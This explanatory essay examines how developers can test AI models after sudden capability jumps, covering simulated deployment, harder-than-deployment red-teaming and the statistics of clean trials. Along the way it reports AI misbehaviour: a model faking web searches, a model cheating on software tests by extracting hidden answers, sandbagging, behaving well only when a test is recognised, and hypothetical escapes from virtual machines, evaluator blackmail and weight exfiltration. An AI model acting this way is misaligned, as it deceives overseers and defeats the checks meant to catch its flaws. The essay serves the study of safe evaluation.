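# Testing an AI model after a sudden capability jump: simulated deployment and red-teaming harder than real use

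## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Companies that build AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, test each new model before releasing it. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line instructions, so testers have to discover it afterwards. Usually a new model is only somewhat better than the last, so most of what testers know about the old one still holds. They can't count on this after a *capability jump*, a large gain in capability from one tested model to the next, beyond what the trend in compute (the computing power spent on training), data and research effort predicted. One proposal for dealing with a jump is to test the new model in simulated use, and with attacks harsher than it would face in real use, before anything depends on how it behaves.

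### Release, watch, correct

Developers learn much of what they know about safety from *deployment*, the real use of a model by the public or inside the company that made it. They release a slightly better model, watch what goes wrong, correct it and build the next. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, note that a company may overlook a capability in its own model, but its users, collectively, will probably find it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI defends learning from deployment in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He argues that if models improve continuously, developers have more than one chance to get safety right, because smaller accidents will come well before very large ones and the lessons will still apply to the next models, which will be fairly similar.

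This way of working is adequate when the surprises are small. GPT-5.1 had a habit new to OpenAI's models. It used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and say it is the only significant new form of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. Reading the earlier model's logs would not have revealed it, because the earlier model did not do it. But a fake search does little harm, so it was acceptable for OpenAI to discover the habit late.

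Suppose a company runs a coding model inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one. After a year of use, the model has never broken out. Whether this is evidence that the model is safe depends on whether it was unable to break out, or could have and did not. Researchers call what a model is able to do its *capability* and what it tends to do its *propensity*. If the model lacked the capability to break out, a year of logs contains almost no information about its propensity to do so, because it never had the opportunity.

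A clumsy attempt at deception would at least leave traces, and people who expect smooth progress put a lot of weight on this. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on why researchers disagree about AI risk, argues that smooth progress guarantees systems "somewhere in between", such as models that have begun to deceive but are still bad at it. Developers can study those systems, so they probably get more than one try. After a true jump, they have no intermediate systems to study.

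*Protecting against sudden capability jumps during training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case in which a hypothetical GPT-6 (unrelated to any released model) suddenly gains vastly superhuman skill at hacking and manipulation. During training, the developer runs its standard tests, which consist of thousands of queries. Some execute code on virtual machines, and others produce text for people to inspect. The model finds an exploit in a virtual machine, or blackmails one of the evaluators, and escapes before the researchers notice its new abilities.

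The argument requires only that the *candidate model* (the new, unreleased model under test) can break out of the virtual machine and that its *predecessor* (the last model already in use, whose behaviour the company knows) could not. In that case, the year of clean logs was a good reason to trust the predecessor in that setting, but it is hardly any reason to trust the candidate, which is a different system.

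### A rehearsal and a harder exam

The proposal is an attempt to replace the lost record with two kinds of test. A *simulated deployment* reproduces the conditions of real use without real consequences. In the version that Williams and colleagues built at OpenAI, testers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the candidate model write the next reply. Only graders see the reply. *Red-teaming* is the deliberate search, by people or by other models, for inputs and situations in which a model misbehaves. The proposal calls for red-teaming severe enough to be a *harder-than-deployment test*, one in which a flawed model fails more often than it would in real use.

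Simulated deployment estimates how often a fault will reach ordinary users, and it can expose faults that no tester thought to look for. But it is poor at finding rare faults, which is why the proposal adds red-teaming. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to contain. The chance of seeing it even once is a little under one in ten. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) made a similar point about agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). It argued that standard testing detects rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that it can create a false sense of safety, and that adversarial testing should play an important part in assessing these agents.

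Adversarial search has the opposite weakness. Searchers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures, so the results give little idea of how often those failures would occur in real use, and they cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought of. So, in theory, simulated deployment and adversarial search make up for each other's weaknesses.

Red teams make their tests harder than real use so that any failure happens first in testing, where it does less harm. For example, if a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, a thousand trials under ordinary conditions will almost certainly miss it. If the red team can devise situations that raise the rate to one in a hundred, the same thousand trials should produce about ten failures, and the developer can find the fault before the model is used in a hospital or a bank. Devising such situations is much harder when nobody has yet seen the fault,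 and much of the dispute over the method is about whether red teams can do it.

Engineers test bridges in a similar way. They load a bridge rated for 40 tonnes with 60, and if it stands, they let 40-tonne lorries across. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a bridge, may detect signs that it is being tested and behave well only for as long as the test lasts.

The bridge comparison also fails in a less obvious way. Weight is a single scale, so a bridge that carries 60 tonnes will also carry 40. Nobody has such a scale for the situations a model can meet. A model might withstand every attack by a red team and still go wrong on a mundane task the team never set. Calculator hacking was a fault of this mundane kind. "Harder" therefore has to mean harder with respect to a particular flaw, because a test that is severe for one flaw may be mild for another.

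Part of the engineering principle still applies. Shah and colleagues hold that the less predictable improvements in performance are, the wider safety margins must be, and a test harder than real use is one way to get a margin. But they also hold that if gains became wholly unpredictable, no one could afford adequate protection.

### Three questions under one word

An *evaluation* is any structured test of a model. The term covers tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards around it hold.

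Finding out what a model can do requires *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out its full ability. Testers who stop too early will underestimate the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats capability results as lower bounds. The test tasks may also have been too narrow, or users who are free to experiment may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. A developer has to guard against at least the capabilities the test demonstrated, but cannot be certain how much further to go. The lower bound is even less informative if the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability in the test.

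Companies have based release decisions mostly on what their models are capable of. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the reasoning they had relied on for a couple of years: if a model can't do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. In the same publication, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, likewise said that the laboratories implicitly use low benchmark scores to justify safety. The argument is good while scores stay low. It weakens as capabilities rise, and a sudden jump can invalidate it between one model and the next.

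The developer then most needs to know the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and capability scores do not measure these. A model that can write malicious software may never do so unasked. Simulated deployment mainly tests propensity, since it counts what the model does in response to ordinary requests, when nobody is pushing it to misbehave. Barak makes the same distinction when he writes about AI systems taking power. He separates skill at hacking or biology from a tendency to act covertly and resist correction, and he thinks good alignment work could reduce such tendencies to zero even as the skills grow.

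A measured rate of misbehaviour holds only for the mix of situations in which the testers measured it. People will ask a much more capable model for different things and give it longer and more consequential jobs, so the predecessor's traffic becomes a worse guide to the candidate's when the developer most needs a good one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that recent traffic may not match what a more capable model will meet.

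Some safeguards are aimed at the model's users, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its conversations, or restricting who may use it. *Containment* restricts the model itself, using technical barriers that keep it from affecting outside systems during testing. For misuse by people, Shah and colleagues use tests of dangerous capabilities to show whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming to show whether they are sufficient. Each kind of test can support a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An "inability" case is based on the model lacking the dangerous capability, and a "red teamed" case on determined testers failing to get past the safeguards.

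A capability jump can invalidate the argument that a model is unable to cause harm, for many dangers at once, and leave the developer relying on the argument from red-teaming. That argument is weaker than it may sound because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, red-teaming can currently measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

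Mixing the questions up leads to bad inferences. Suppose a developer puts the candidate model in a virtual machine with a way out, and the model stays in. It may have lacked the skill to find the opening, found it and left it alone, or tried it and been stopped by a monitor. A developer who wants to give the model wider access needs to know which of these happened, because wider access may come with other openings and fewer monitors. The model could also have stayed in because it took the setup for a test, despite being both able and inclined to leave.

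### Before which deployment?

A model tested "before release" may already be in real use, because the company that made it can start using it (*internal deployment*) long before the public gets it (*public deployment*). METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal deployment carries dangers of its own. The model could try to sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. Some of this could happen during training, too early for tests scheduled just before a public launch to catch it.

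Barak is confident in learning about models by releasing them, but in the discussion under his post he agrees that a world with no competition and only internal deployment would be risky. There would be no outside users to find problems the company had missed.

A model whose capabilities have just jumped therefore has to be tested before the company's own staff start to rely on it. The tests are also the model's first contact with anything outside its training, so the containment around them must suit a model whose abilities nobody has yet measured. In the LessWrong story, the model escaped through the standard tests, and the post proposes beginning with tests that give the model very little to act on.

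### Where the idea is found

The proposal has no identifiable single origin. Its parts appear in different places, usually developed for other purposes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* described the adversarial part in 2018 as a way to find rare failures in agents, but did not address jumps in capability between models. Shah and colleagues would give the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosen the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the testers do. But their overall strategy assumes that gradual increases in compute and research effort will not produce large jumps in capability.

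The closest thing to an explicit statement of this idea is in the 2025 forum debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the gap between AI that cannot take over the world and AI that can as the central difficulty. In one reply to Barak's post, a hypothetical cautious company tricks a copy of its model into overrating its chances of a successful takeover, so that the copy makes its attempt early and under extra security, where a failure would do less damage. The reply also lists reasons the plan might not work, including that the company would not know how the model makes its decision.

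OpenAI's simulated deployment is much further along than any of this, and its researchers have checked its forecasts against real traffic. But they did so on successive GPT-5 models, where each step was of ordinary size. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning changes in what a model is equipped to do.

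## Do AI capabilities jump, and would a developer notice?

People who disagree about whether capabilities jump are often measuring progress against different things, such as calendar time or inputs like compute, data and research effort. Suppose a company's models usually gain ten points a year on some broad index, and then a new model gains ten points in a month. If the company put a year's worth of inputs into that month, the gain is a jump in calendar time but is expected for that much input. If it put in only a usual month's worth, the gain is a jump by both measures. Only the second case is a capability jump in the strict sense, because the company could have forecast the first from its own budget. In both cases, the testers have only a month to prepare, and the failure rates they measured on the old model are a poor guide to the new one.

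Jumps also differ in breadth. A model may improve at everything, or it may suddenly become good at one thing, such as finding flaws in software, while its other abilities barely change.

### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety strategy relies on what Shah and colleagues call *approximate continuity*, the assumption that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data. They do not assume that progress will be smooth over time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, monthly progress could jump, but the assumption would still hold because research effort would have jumped too.

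If it holds, a developer can extrapolate from current models and build defences a few steps ahead, such as stronger containment before models can copy their own weights. Otherwise, the developer has to be ready for almost any ability at any time.

Under this assumption, Shah and colleagues still consider a sudden gain acceptable if it is not too large, too frequent or too general. A gain is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. They chose this threshold because the harms they worry about depend on complex plans, which an unreliable model would bungle. Sudden gains must also be rare enough for a developer to deal with each one at reasonable expense. And each gain should be confined to a narrow skill, because the model's other weaknesses will then probably stop it from accomplishing much in the real world.

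That last argument seems right for harms like a long-running fraud, which takes many skills. It is less reassuring when a single skill is enough to do damage, or when a human accomplice can supply the missing ones. In December 2026, US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. In *AI #197*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi responded by warning that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering in advance. He was writing before the facts were clear, so the episode may turn out to provide little evidence about jumps.

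### The case for smooth progress

Shah and colleagues support their assumption with four claims, the first about the history of technology. They argue that large jumps are rare when many people are working hard to improve something, because the work splits into many subproblems. If the parts depend on one another, a breakthrough in one has little effect until the others catch up. If they can replace one another, good luck on some tends to offset bad luck on others. A search by Grace and colleagues found several events equal to more than a century of earlier progress, but Grace judged a jump in AI to be fairly unlikely.

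AI research may depend more on a few large advances than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains in training efficiency that it extrapolates. But it finds that the size of such gains depends strongly on how much compute a developer uses, so even a very big idea may raise efficiency gradually, as training runs grow.

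The second claim is that broad capabilities have scaled smoothly so far. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. In another, predictions over a tenfold increase in compute were off by as much as 20 points, so a fairly large surprise is still possible.

Performance on a single task does sometimes jump. For single tasks, Shah and colleagues claim only that models almost never go from guessing to more than 90% in one round of scaling. Most reported jumps are of 50 percentage points or less. The few dramatic exceptions include GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. Both followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute, which is unusual between one model and the next.

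Finally, they find the specific stories about future jumps unconvincing. The one they take most seriously is that crossing some threshold, perhaps in coherent reasoning, could unlock many abilities at once. Something like this already happens on a small scale. For example, asking a model to reason step by step only helps once the model is large enough. But averaged over many tasks, the results of step-by-step reasoning still improve smoothly as models get larger.

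All of this evidence comes from scaling up familiar methods. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a radically different training technique might start well above the current trend, though they think this unlikely. Something similar was arguably already under way in October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. They credited new ways of training models to reason, and said that such gains had come largely without bigger training runs. This would have looked like a jump to someone who counted only the compute in training runs, but could be called ordinary progress if research effort was counted too.

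A lot depends on what counts as "inputs", and nobody can measure research ideas directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Its central estimates range from 4 to 20 times less, depending on the family of models used, and the 95% intervals run from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. With that much uncertainty, a developer could describe almost any capability gain as on trend after the fact.

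### The dispute over emergent abilities

The claim about single tasks comes from a debate that began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which appear in large models but not small ones and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most reported cases were artefacts of how researchers scored the answers.

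If a task's answer is ten symbols long and counts as correct only if every symbol is right, a model that gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 90.4%. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but the score seems to jump. Giving credit for partly correct answers would have shown the steady improvement. Having few models to compare can also make progress look sudden, because a smooth curve can look like a step when there are only five points on it.

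This matters less for safety, because someone attacking a hospital's network needs the whole attack to work and gains nothing from partial success. Shah and colleagues accept that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that counts, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only with hindsight. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) still described the question as open, but called the overall trend "steady rather than sudden".

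### What happened in 2026

Broad public measures mostly support that description. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best score rises by 14 or 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the usual rate, so there is no jump on this index.

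ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression. It tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments for itself, all of which people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, both on the standard *harness* (the software that connects a model to a test) that the foundation uses to compare models like for like.

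This is a jump in calendar time, on one kind of task. Developers released other models along the way, and 62.7% is still not reliable, so models didn't go from incapable to reliable in one step. Outsiders can't tell whether capability grew faster than the inputs, because the companies don't publish what they spent on it.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is always the same amount of heating. A capability score can rise sharply because a model has improved enormously, or because many of the tasks are about equally hard and the model has just become good enough to do them. For the same reason, Epoch's steady line may not show steady improvement in capability.

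The strongest candidate for a dangerous jump is in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the general public, was the first model to finish the attack.

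The model started from halfway and improved a lot in the number of steps it completed. It also went from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it, much as in the ten-symbol example. A network's defenders care about completed attacks, so for them this was a jump, though a narrow one. It probably wasn't a fluke at one company, because Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in the same month that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the attack.

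### The view from inside a company

Insiders may see an acceleration that outsiders can't. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

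METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Whether Mythos was a jump also depends on the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index. It was above trend on Anthropic's index, which probably draws on more internal benchmarks.

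The acceleration may not count as a jump under DeepMind's definition. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI had added to the research effort, and capabilities had risen as a result. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

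Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety work too, so that preparation keeps pace when measured by the labour put into it. Testing may not speed up in the same way. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities before its release, and used five tasks. If models improve twice as fast, ten days is a larger share of the time between models.

The same test runs can show a break in the trend or no break, depending on how performance is measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts at designing AI experiments. The leading models' performance doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that, when measured by how little compute they needed to match an expert's result. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout when measured by the quality of their final results.

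### How a developer could miss a jump

A test can only reveal a jump if the predecessor's score leaves room for improvement. If the predecessor gets 97%, a slightly better model and a vastly better one will both score close to 100%. Developers have had this problem repeatedly. Transformer gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard for AI, on which models reached human level within a year of its release in 2023.

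METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Estimates below 16 hours were already imprecise. METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

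METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and that METR trusts none of these figures.

In November 2026 METR added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on another outlet's account, reports that the best models can now manage tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to handle tasks four times as long in about seven months. METR's own update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder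 to measure*.

Averages can also hide a jump. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. A breakdown by type of work gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. A sharp rise in one small category might hardly have moved the overall figure.

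Testers sometimes fail to bring out an ability that a model already has. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a later project gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but on the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

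Better tools can therefore cause a jump after testing ends. Shah and colleagues note that studies of smooth scaling could miss such jumps because they often keep the tools fixed. They worry most about techniques that outsiders discover after release, because users would suddenly gain abilities that no safety test had covered.

A model might also hide a jump by sandbagging. Training it to do its best may work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known flaws. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that nobody can write training examples for a type of attack that no human has thought of. After a large jump, abilities that people can't demonstrate may be the ones a developer most needs to know about.

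A company's own staff might notice a jump, but their impressions are hard to turn into evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a bigger sample and more finely graded answers. Infobae reports that in the later investigation, staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

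### Warning signs before the danger

Developers don't expect to catch every dangerous ability the moment it appears, so their safety frameworks rely on *precursor capabilities*, easier skills that a model should acquire before the dangerous one. If a model can't find simple flaws in software, it presumably can't carry out a whole attack, and the developer can continue to the next test.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that this reasoning is unsafe. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill may be smaller than testers expect, so a model could acquire both between consecutive tests. The same improvement may also produce both at once. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from the material it is working with.

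This shows that developers can't count on a warning, but it doesn't show that warnings are usually absent. There was a warning on AISI's simulated network, where Opus 4.6 got halfway before Mythos Preview reached the end. It came only about two months ahead, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests a backstop for when capabilities advance quickly. Most tests are much easier than causing the harm they are meant to rule out, so he would add *limit evals*, the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. These tests are slow and expensive, but a model could improve a great deal before passing one. A model that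 passed might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no practical test could then establish that. Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model can help, and put costly protections in place.

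## What does passing a harder test prove?

Suppose a developer can't rule out that a candidate model has some dangerous ability, and the model never fails a test that is harder than deployment. The developer wants to use this result to set a limit on how often the model will fail in real use. Ordinary statistics are enough to estimate the failure rate in the test from the clean trials. Extending that estimate to real use requires knowing how much harder the test was for this particular model, and a capability jump makes that very difficult to know.

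### Counting clean trials

Call the failure rate in the test p_T. If the trials are independent, the model's chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p_T)ⁿ. With 3,000 trials and a failure rate of 0.1%, this chance is about 5%, and with any higher failure rate it is smaller. So after 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p_T is at most about 0.1%. In general the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.)

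The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. The probability that the candidate's rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test. After a capability jump, the developer has little basis for judging how plausible that was.

Even a very long run of tests without a failure can mislead. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes a simulated humanoid that fell over about once in 110,000 attempts. If testers had run 300,000 random trials, more than it took to train the agent, they would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

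The rule of three also assumes that someone notices every failure. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, they more cautiously assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With a sample of about 700,000, this gave a limit of 0.00286%, or 286 failures in 10 million uses, which is nearly seven times the rule of three's limit.

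### How much harder was the test?

The *acceleration factor*, k, is the failure rate in the test, p_T, divided by the failure rate in deployment, p_D. If k is 50, the model fails 50 times as often in the test as in real use. If the model has no failures in n test trials, 3/(nk) is an upper limit on p_D.

With 3,000 clean trials and a k of 50, the limit is 0.002%. Reaching the same limit under ordinary conditions would take 150,000 clean trials. A rate of 0.002% would still mean 200 failures in 10 million uses. That may be acceptable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it deletes a hospital's records. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million uses would take 600,000 clean trials at the same k.

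Suppose k was 50 for the predecessor but is 0.5 for the candidate, so the candidate fails half as often in the test as in real use. This might happen because its main flaw appears in long, routine jobs that the red team left out, or because it behaves well only when it recognises a test. The same 3,000 clean trials then give an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate in real use, or up to 20,000 failures in 10 million uses. The developer can't tell from the results whether k is 50 or 0.5, because it sees 3,000 passes either way.

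The developer also can't measure the candidate's k in advance. One of the two rates in the ratio is the deployment rate it is trying to find out, and a test without failures doesn't provide an estimate of the other. So it has to use a k from earlier models, and even modest doubt about whether that k carries over can greatly raise the limit on failures. If the developer is 90% sure that k is 50 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5, the weighted average of the two limits is 2,180 failures, about eleven times the original 200.

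There is some evidence on how stable k is between models. For successive GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues list failure rates on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, alongside the rates in ChatGPT traffic. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough k for each kind of misbehaviour:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
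|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,200 | 1,300 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Hate | 1,000 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 50 | 210 | 80 | 180 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |

The value of k stayed roughly the same for violence, fell almost ninefold over two releases for hate, and rose fourfold in one release for violent wrongdoing. None of these models was a capability jump over the previous one.

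The most worrying result is GPT-5.4's score on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. It failed on 0.0% of them, yet it failed in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies in real use. If the developer had applied GPT-5.2's k of about 580 to a run of more than about 45 prompts with no failures, its upper limit for the failure rate in real use would have been below the true rate. The test correctly indicated that this misbehaviour would become rarer, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

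The hard prompts about extremism were even less informative. All four models scored 0.0% on them, while the rate in real traffic ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. When the real rate of any kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of 13 cases.

One possible reason is that developers fix the failures they know about, so a collection of old failures becomes easier more quickly than real traffic does. Something similar happened with one humanoid in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The researchers replayed every starting position it had fallen from during training, and it stayed upright each time, but it still fell from other positions.

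### What holds for any model

There is a weaker limit that doesn't depend on k. If no situation is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test, then p_D is at most c times p_T, whatever flaws the model has.

To see why, let D(x) be the probability of meeting situation x in deployment, T(x) the probability of meeting it in the test, and f(x) the model's chance of failing there. Adding up over all situations,

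p_D = Σ D(x) f(x) ≤ Σ c T(x) f(x) = c p_T.

The number c is never below 1. The probabilities in each column add up to 1, so a test that makes some situations more likely than they are in deployment must make others less likely. A test drawn entirely from real traffic has a c of 1, and no harder test can improve on that without an assumption about the model.

A test drawn half from real traffic and half from adversarial cases has a c of 2, because each real situation is at least half as likely in the test as in deployment. So 3,000 clean trials guarantee only that p_D is at most 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in 10 million uses. This matches the figure in the example where k fell to 0.5, for the same reason. In the worst case the model fails only on real traffic, so only the 1,500 trials drawn from real traffic count as evidence. If the test contains only adversarial cases, some real situations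 never appear in it, so c is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Any gain from making a test harder therefore depends on a belief about where the model fails. For the predecessor, the developer may have good evidence for this belief, because it has seen that model's failures in real traffic and can check that the red team's cases resemble them. After a jump, the candidate can do jobs that the predecessor couldn't, and may fail at them in new ways.

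A jump can also weaken the coverage guarantee, because D(x) changes when people start to use a more capable model differently. If 5% of the candidate's work is of a kind that never appears in the old logs, the model could pass every test drawn from those logs and still fail at all of that work. The guarantee also requires x to include everything the model can perceive, so if anything reveals the test, the model isn't facing the same situation as in deployment.

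Red-teaming is still useful, since finding a fault is valuable even if nobody can say how common it is. But these limits are a reason to keep some real traffic in the test and report those results separately. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* similarly suggests running random and adversarial testing side by side. The tester uses the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures, and the estimate from the adversarial tests otherwise. This at most doubles the number of trials.

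### How engineers justify an acceleration factor

Engineers who test hardware also need to know k, and they are better able to work it out. In accelerated life testing, they run a component at a higher temperature or voltage than in normal use, so that it wears out in weeks rather than decades. For many faults in electronics, they calculate k from the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up with temperature. The result depends on the activation energy, which differs from fault to fault. A chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as a chip at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, but only about 22 times as fast if it is 0.5. Engineers who assumed 0.7 when the true value was 0.5 would overestimate the chip's life by a factor of more than three.

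The calculation works only for faults that heat speeds up. A hot, dry oven won't reveal corrosion caused by damp, and it may melt a part that would never melt in use. Engineers can at least open the failed parts and check what went wrong. For AI models, nobody has an equation that relates the severity of a red team's prompts to the failure rate in ordinary use.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because the tests measure behaviour. Human drivers in the United States crash about twice per million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is as safe takes hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues described a method that needs far fewer miles. They trained the simulated cars around the car being tested to drive naturally most of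 the time, but at selected moments one of them would make an adversarial manoeuvre. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car being tested crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives, compared with 0.000016% in natural traffic, so k was about 20,000.

The researchers estimated the real crash rate by weighting each crash by how likely its circumstances were in natural traffic compared with the test, rather than by dividing by an assumed k. For example, if a manoeuvre happens in one natural drive in 10,000 but in one test drive in 10, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique is called *importance sampling*. If the testers misjudge where the vehicle is weak, the estimate is noisier but still right on average, provided that the test includes every situation in which the vehicle can fail.

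Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests to reach a set level of precision, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. That is about 2,100 times fewer tests, a smaller reduction than k because the crashes carried unequal weights. The same test, without adjustment, also gave accurate results for a second driving system and was about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic.

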